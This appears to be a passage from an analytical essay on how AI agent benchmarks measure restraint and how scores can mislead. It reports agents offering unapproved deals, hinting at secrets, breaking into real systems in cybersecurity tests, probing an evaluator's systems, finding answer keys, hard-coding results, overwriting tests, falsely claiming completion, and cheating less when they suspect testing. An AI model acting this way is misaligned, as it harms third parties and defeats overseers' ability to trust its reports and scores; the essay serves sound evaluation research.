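Before using a task, the researchers test these conditions by replaying a *reference run*, a correctly completed workday that must pass every check. They also replay about seven deliberately wrong paths per task, 690 in all, each of which must fail the checks written for it. In one, the agent promises the advertiser next Thursday at 9:30. Together, the wrong paths fail 92.8% of the checks, which leaves about 41 that no replay has shown can fail. The knowable condition is the hardest to verify because a program can confirm that the contract is in the folder, but a person has to judge whether its wording conveys the rule.

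The researchers ran 11 models three times per task, nine of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows six of the models at their highest settings.

| Model | Workdays passed, single run | Passed at least once in three | Passed all three times | Failed checks that require action | Failed checks that require restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 5.5% | 14.2% |
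| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% | 6.9% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 6.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% | 9.4% | 20.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 35.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17.7% | 35.5% | 5.4% | 16.4% | 40.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra passed 84.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs (pass@3) and 50.0% in all three (pass^3). The difference comes from 32 tasks that it passed in some runs and failed in others. In half of those tasks, the agent did something prohibited in at least one failing run. In the advertiser task, for example, it met all 12 checks in one run but offered airtime without approval in the other two. It tried to correct one offer later in the day, but the advertiser had already read it.

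In the last two columns, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Muse Wonder failed similar shares of the checks that require action, but DeepSeek failed twice as many of those that require restraint. Reporting the two kinds of failure separately is useful because it shows that a developer trying to improve DeepSeek would do better to start with its restraint than with how much of the work it finishes.

Agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet on their own with what they had been given. They passed 69.7% of those that depended on relationships with other people, and 61.3% of the subset concerning discretion and fairness. The most common failure in that subset was to decline to share a secret but hint at what it was.

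More reasoning helped agents to finish work more than it helped them to hold back. Across the nine models, the higher effort level cut failures to act by 30%, from 17.9 to 12.5 per 100 checks, and failures to hold back by 10%, from 27.9 to 25.1. Just over half of the drop in failures to act came from agents still being active when action was needed, for example because they no longer signed off early or waited past a deadline. Such persistence wouldn't stop an agent from making an unapproved promise. The two percentage cuts clearly differ, but the difference between the falls in percentage points, compared task by task, just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

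The two kinds of check also cover different situations, so agents may fail the restraint checks more often partly because those situations are harder. A cleaner comparison would pair each workday with a copy in which the sales manager has already approved the offer. An agent with good judgment would make the offer only in the approved copy, while a timid agent would withhold it in both.

Barres and colleagues also argue that general capability is a weak predictor of whether a model keeps information confidential. Epoch AI's capability index correlated with pass rates at *r* = 0.30 on confidentiality checks, compared with 0.87 on the other checks. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it rests on 36 checks and the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. When those four models and two of their successors are excluded, the difference between the correlations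 is no longer significant.

Results from 54 professionals who did some of the same workdays help show whether the limits match what people expect at work. The average agent beat the professionals by 26 percentage points on the checks an agent could meet alone, but by only 1 point on discretion and fairness, which could be chance. The professionals were at an unfamiliar company with a clock running at eight times normal speed, so they would presumably do better in their own jobs. Of the 286 missed checks they explained, they said they would certainly or probably have met 204 at their own workplace. This supports most of the rules, though participants commonly complained that the simulated companies were stricter about hierarchy than their own.

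### When the stated boundary is not the real one

A mistake in building the environment can also give an agent a false idea of its limits. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise or limit where the agents could search.

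A prompt containing "you have no internet access" describes the environment instead of giving an instruction such as "do not use the internet." An agent that believes the description may assume that everything it can reach is part of the exercise. If it then attacks a real company, the testers can't easily tell whether it misunderstood the situation or disregarded a limit.

Anthropic changed its diagnosis for this reason. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After replaying parts of the runs with altered evidence, the company concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing.

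The replays suggest that a clearer boundary would have prevented some of the harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive. It kept going as evidence grew that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

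A test of restraint therefore needs a technical boundary around a written one. The technical boundary keeps the agent away from anything real, and testers should try every route out before the run begins. The instructions should name the systems that are in scope, and the sealed environment should also contain systems that the agent could attack but is not allowed to. Giving the agent live internet access removes much of the technical boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions. In a test like that, testers have to rely mainly on a written scope and live monitoring.

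Anthropic has since built simulated exercises on this pattern, including one where the agent can capture the flag only by going outside the stated scope, so the grader has to count stopping as the correct result. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so their rates on real systems could differ.

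## Whether the scores can be checked

Anthropic designed, ran and graded the exercises in which Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs. To check that figure, or any other benchmark score, an outsider needs to know what situation the agent faced, what it did and how the grader judged it. For the bicycle-shop task, the outsider would need eight records.

| Record | How the score could change |
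|---|---|
| Environment version | An update delays the second supplier's deliveries until Saturday, so no agent can pass |
| Seed | The tester tries several seeds and publishes the best result |
| Harness | One harness reminds the agent to recheck its orders and another doesn't |
| Full action log | The agent passes by finding the grader's answers, and nobody notices |
| State snapshots | The agent deletes a customer's booking, which a check of the order alone would miss |
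| Grader code | The grader looks for the word "ordered" in the agent's report, not for an order in the database |
| Exclusions | The tester discards some failed runs as technical faults |
| Cost and limits | One agent gets three hours and another gets one |

Reporting only the best seed and discarding some failures are together enough to make an agent look much better than it is. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task. If a tester runs 100 tasks on each of five seeds and publishes only the best result, the reported score will be about 56% on average. If the tester then discards ten of the failures as technical faults, the score rises to 62% (56 passes in 90 runs). Every counted pass is genuine, so a reader would need the full list of seeds and exclusions to detect the problem.

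Even with all eight records, a rerun may test a different model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name or telling anyone. Companies that resell access may also use one name for versions of a model that are compressed to different degrees.

### What the logs reveal

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a common harness with a public ranking, because published results were hard to compare. They tested nine models from 2025 on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs costing about $40,000, and published every log. They then used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts, violated instructions and technical faults.

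In eight runs of AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent found the official answer in an online copy of the dataset or in a paper instead of doing the research. Eight runs would barely change a score, but the next model may search more persistently and score higher by finding more answers this way. On the other two benchmarks, some agents hard-coded plausible results to pass the tests. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card.

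Logs also show failures that weren't the agent's fault. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent hit at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though many of those runs might have failed anyway. AssistantBench's instructions told agents to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find it, but the harness's instructions specified a different format. Some agents therefore explained why they weren't answering, and the grader marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

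The most damaging fault was that a harness in τ-bench's official code gave agents worked examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded all results from that harness.

A language model reading logs will miss some cases. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the runs the model had flagged, which shows how often it raised false alarms but not how much it missed. AISI tested its own cheating monitor against cases that people had found by hand, and still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. A results table would show one of AISI's cybersecurity runs as an ordinary failure, although the agent had tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A configuration error had made the task impossible, and the agent wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get in, which set off a security alert.

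### A valid task and a valid grader

A benchmark can publish everything and still measure the wrong thing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reduce the problem to two links:

$$\text{has the ability} \iff \text{completes the task} \iff \text{passes the grader}.$$

The first link is *task validity*, which fails if an agent can complete the task without the ability being tested, or if an agent with that ability can't complete it. The second is *outcome validity*, which fails if the grader passes bad work or rejects good work. Zhu and colleagues turned these into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and eight had weaknesses that their developers didn't acknowledge. The table shows five of the ten, along with CVE-Bench, a security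 benchmark that Zhu and colleagues repaired using the checklist.

| Benchmark | Fault | Where it lies | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes every impossible request | Task and grader | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | Task | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the input numbers but not their shape or memory layout | Grader | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
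| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant additions and accepts some empty answers | Grader | Scores overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release | Task and grader | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
| CVE-Bench | A delay command in the database log counts as an attack even if it never ran | Grader | Success overstated by 32.5 points |

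The 38% and 100% are scores that an empty or cheating agent could get, so published scores weren't necessarily wrong by that much. For example, an agent that reads the airline's rules and correctly refuses a refund deserves its pass. The 31 and 28 points, however, come from re-examining real agents' work.

The impossible requests in τ-bench also show that the two links can be hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues describe the fault as a bad task in one place and list it under bad grading in another. It would help if the designer added something the agent has to look up before refusing, or if the grader checked that the agent told the customer why it refused.

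Small scoring errors can change a ranking a lot. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of SWE-bench Verified in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks despite submitting incorrect fixes. Correcting these results changed 24% of the top 50 places, because many entries had nearly the same score.

Two of the checks take almost no effort. A builder can run an agent that does nothing, which should score close to zero, and a reference solution, which should pass every time. CoworkerBench went further by replaying both correct and deliberately wrong workdays.

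### Code, model and human graders

KernelBench's grader was a program that made the same grading error every time. Outsiders could find the error by reading the code, and once someone fixes such a program, they can regrade old work with little effort. A program checks only what its author thought of, though. It can confirm that an order exists but can't easily assess whether an apology to a customer was sincere.

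A language model can grade layouts, reports and conversations, but its verdicts are harder to audit. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses two model graders for visual work, one that reads the code and one that looks at screenshots and recordings. On 50 tasks, the model graders' agreement with four human experts was very high, with a kappa of 0.93.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent had to draw a game board 640 pixels wide, give or take four, in the centre of a page. One line of code could have measured the board, but two graders assessed it instead. The grader that read the code gave it 2 out of 10 because the board was 600 pixels wide and off-centre. The grader that looked at the page gave it 8 and marked the size and position as correct. Their average is 5, which matches neither assessment and falls just below the pass mark of 6.

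AgencyBench also uses the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, for both the simulated user that tells the agent which requirements it has missed and the grader that reads the code. If the model misreads a requirement, the agent may revise its work to match the misreading and then get credit for it. Agreement with humans won't reveal this problem.

People can check both program and model graders, but they are slow and expensive, and they can disagree, as HORIZON's two experts did about why runs had failed. A sensible division is for programs to check whatever they can measure, models to grade the rest, and people to regrade a random sample that includes passes. Publishing each grader's verdict and reasons separately would let outsiders spot cases like the 600-pixel board.

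### One model in three harnesses

AgencyBench has 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, such as building a game in stages. A scenario takes about 90 tool calls and a million tokens. The researchers ran six models on ten of the scenarios, in their own harness and in Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses for building agents.

| Model | AgencyBench's harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
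| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 beats GPT-5.2 by 17.8 points in Anthropic's harness and loses by 11.6 in OpenAI's. A developer could truthfully advertise either result.

Li, Shi and colleagues conclude that commercial models do best in their own company's harness. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-5.2 gains only 1.3 points from OpenAI's harness, too small a difference to mean much over ten scenarios, and there was no Google harness in which to test Gemini 3 Pro. MiniMax M2 and GLM-4.6 also improved in Anthropic's harness, so it may suit several models well. But Opus 4.5's 20.5-point rise there and Kimi's 12.8-point fall in OpenAI's harness are large enough to take seriously.

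Putting every model in the same harness therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. On two benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a harness built for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons. Testing models in a common harness shows which does best with those particular tools, while testing each in its best harness comes closer to measuring what a customer could buy. Benchmark developers should publish both scores, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra.

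### Repairing a benchmark and regrading its tasks

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repaired their benchmark after repeated use exposed its faults. Three errors in the harness or its settings had stopped some tasks from producing any score. The team also separated the grader from the agent's running programs, cleared the grader's files before the agent resumed work, and searched successful runs for signs that the agent had seen hidden material. They reran whatever was affected.

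The new version keeps the 46 original tasks and adds 31. Thirty of the new tasks are *reconstruction* tasks, in which the agent must reproduce the behaviour of a scientific or engineering program that it can't see. The agent gets six worked examples, and the grader tests its program on three others that the builders withheld.

The average score of 15 models on the reconstruction tasks is 0.221 if only complete solutions count and 0.653 if the grader gives credit for each of six stages. Assuming that complete solutions earn full marks under both rules, incomplete ones averaged about 0.55 with partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring gives them zero, the same as runs that achieved nothing.

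Average progress gives the higher figure, but that figure depends on how much credit the builders gave each stage, and a program that gets a chemical reaction half right may be useless to a chemist. Although average progress is better for comparing agents when nearly all of them fail, anyone deciding whether to rely on an agent will learn more from how many tasks it completes. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.69 to 0.67 on average progress and by 48.1% to 41.6% on tasks at least 95% complete. That lead comes from the new tasks, since Sol is slightly ahead on the rest.

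The time limit also affects the ranking. Agents had three hours per task, and the grader recorded their progress every 30 minutes. A one-hour limit would have put Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro 13th instead of eighth. Hunyuan needed fewer steps than GPT-5.6 Sol to solve a task, but each step took 141 seconds, so the ranking partly reflects server speed.

The harness also makes the scores more generous than they look. When an agent says it has finished, the harness checks the work and tells the agent to continue if the check fails. On tasks it never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed completion 24 times on average. An owner who asked it for brake pads would probably accept the first claim. The scores therefore measure whether an agent can complete a task within three hours when a checker catches its false claims of completion. They are much weaker evidence of whether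 its first claim is right.

The paper also shows why outsiders need the underlying records. It describes all 15 models as sharing one harness, but according to a chart note, the two Gemini entries used a different one. Gemini 3.8 Flash made 836 model calls per task, more than three times the average, and readers can't tell how much of that is due to the model rather than the harness. Ten of the 1,155 possible runs have no score and are counted as zeros in at least one chart.

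Few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment. At list prices, one pass through the 77 tasks costs about $285 with Hunyuan, $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, and roughly $56,000 for all 15 models together. Discounts for text that the model has already processed would lower these costs, but measuring pass^5 would multiply them by five. An auditor with the saved final states and the grader's code could instead recompute every score without paying for model calls, then rerun a few random tasks to check that the saved states are genuine.

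### Public generators and private seeds

Zhu and colleagues' checklist asks builders to publish their tasks and harness and also to keep the tasks out of training data, but these aims conflict. Because anyone can download τ-bench's airline tasks, Zhu and colleagues could show that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on them. The same fault in a secret test might have gone unnoticed for years. But publication also let agents find AssistantBench's answers online.

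One compromise is to publish the generator and keep the seeds secret until the test is over. Outsiders can then inspect the templates, the solver and the grader, and generate as many practice tasks as they like, without knowing which tasks will count. The tester can publish a *hash* of the seeds in advance to prove that it didn't pick convenient ones afterwards. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the seeds and practically impossible to reverse. When the tester reveals the seeds, anyone can recompute the hash, regenerate the tasks and rerun the grader. The seeds have to be long random numbers, because anyone could find a small seed such as 7 by hashing 1, 2, 3 and so on until one matched.

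Keeping the seeds private protects the answers but not the task template, which a model can learn from practice tasks, as Berseth's small model did on Agentick. The seeds also stop being private once they are used, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the tasks there. Each round therefore needs new seeds, and the tester should rerun a few older agents on them to check that the new tasks aren't easier.

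The three withheld examples in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 are some evidence that hidden instances work. An agent can't pass by copying the six public outputs, and GPT-6 Astra's average of 0.93 on these tasks suggests that it had worked out the general behaviour. But withholding examples only prevents copying within a run. If the benchmark reuses the same three in every round, developers could gradually tune their models to them.

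A direct test would give one agent three sets of equally difficult tasks: some from seeds revealed a year ago, some from fresh seeds, and some from a new template that calls for the same ability. Suppose it scores 85%, 70% and 45%. The 15-point drop from old seeds to fresh ones would suggest that it had memorised old tasks, which private seeds would fix. The further 25-point drop on the new template would suggest that it had learned the original template, and only new templates would fix that. The hard part would be calibrating the difficulty, and the best way to do that is probably to run agents too old to have trained on any of the tasks.

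### Suspicion of being tested

Secret seeds hide the answers, but the agent may still work out that it is taking a test. This matters most for scores on conduct. If an agent leaves the shop's payment card alone because it suspects someone is watching, the score doesn't show what it would do in a real shop.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence moved Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. It also agrees with a talk by Apollo Research's Hobbhahn (2025), *Eval Awareness is Becoming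 a Problem*, which reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested and less when they increased it.

A larger comparison points the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised its score if the description was correct and lowered it if the description was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

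The two results may be compatible. In peralice's experiment, the agent was told that the test measured behaviour, so it learned part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was being tested. If knowing the purpose is what changes behaviour, an agent that guesses it correctly will look better than it is, and one that guesses wrongly may look worse. No standard correction can turn a test score into a rate for real use, because the error can go in either direction.

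The size of the error is hard to estimate even when its direction is known. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 34% of runs when it believes the work is real and in 7% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 90% of the time, the benchmark will report 9.7%. An auditor could look only at the runs where the agent suspected nothing, but a set of 200 would include about 20 of them, which gives a standard error of more than 10 points. Those runs would also tend to come from the most convincing tasks, which may differ from the others in how tempting the violation is.

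The usual evidence for identifying runs in which the agent suspected a test is its written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that let overseers track an agent through its actions and written reasoning are weakening. A transcript that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the agent didn't suspect one.

More realistic tests should help, and AISI has built a tool that imitates the settings in which companies deploy agents. But a tester can show that a simulation is realistic enough only by comparing it with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI acknowledges that privacy usually keeps outside evaluators from seeing data on real use. A developer could instead run an auditor's grader on its own records and release only the totals, though the auditor would then have to trust the developer's choice of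 records.
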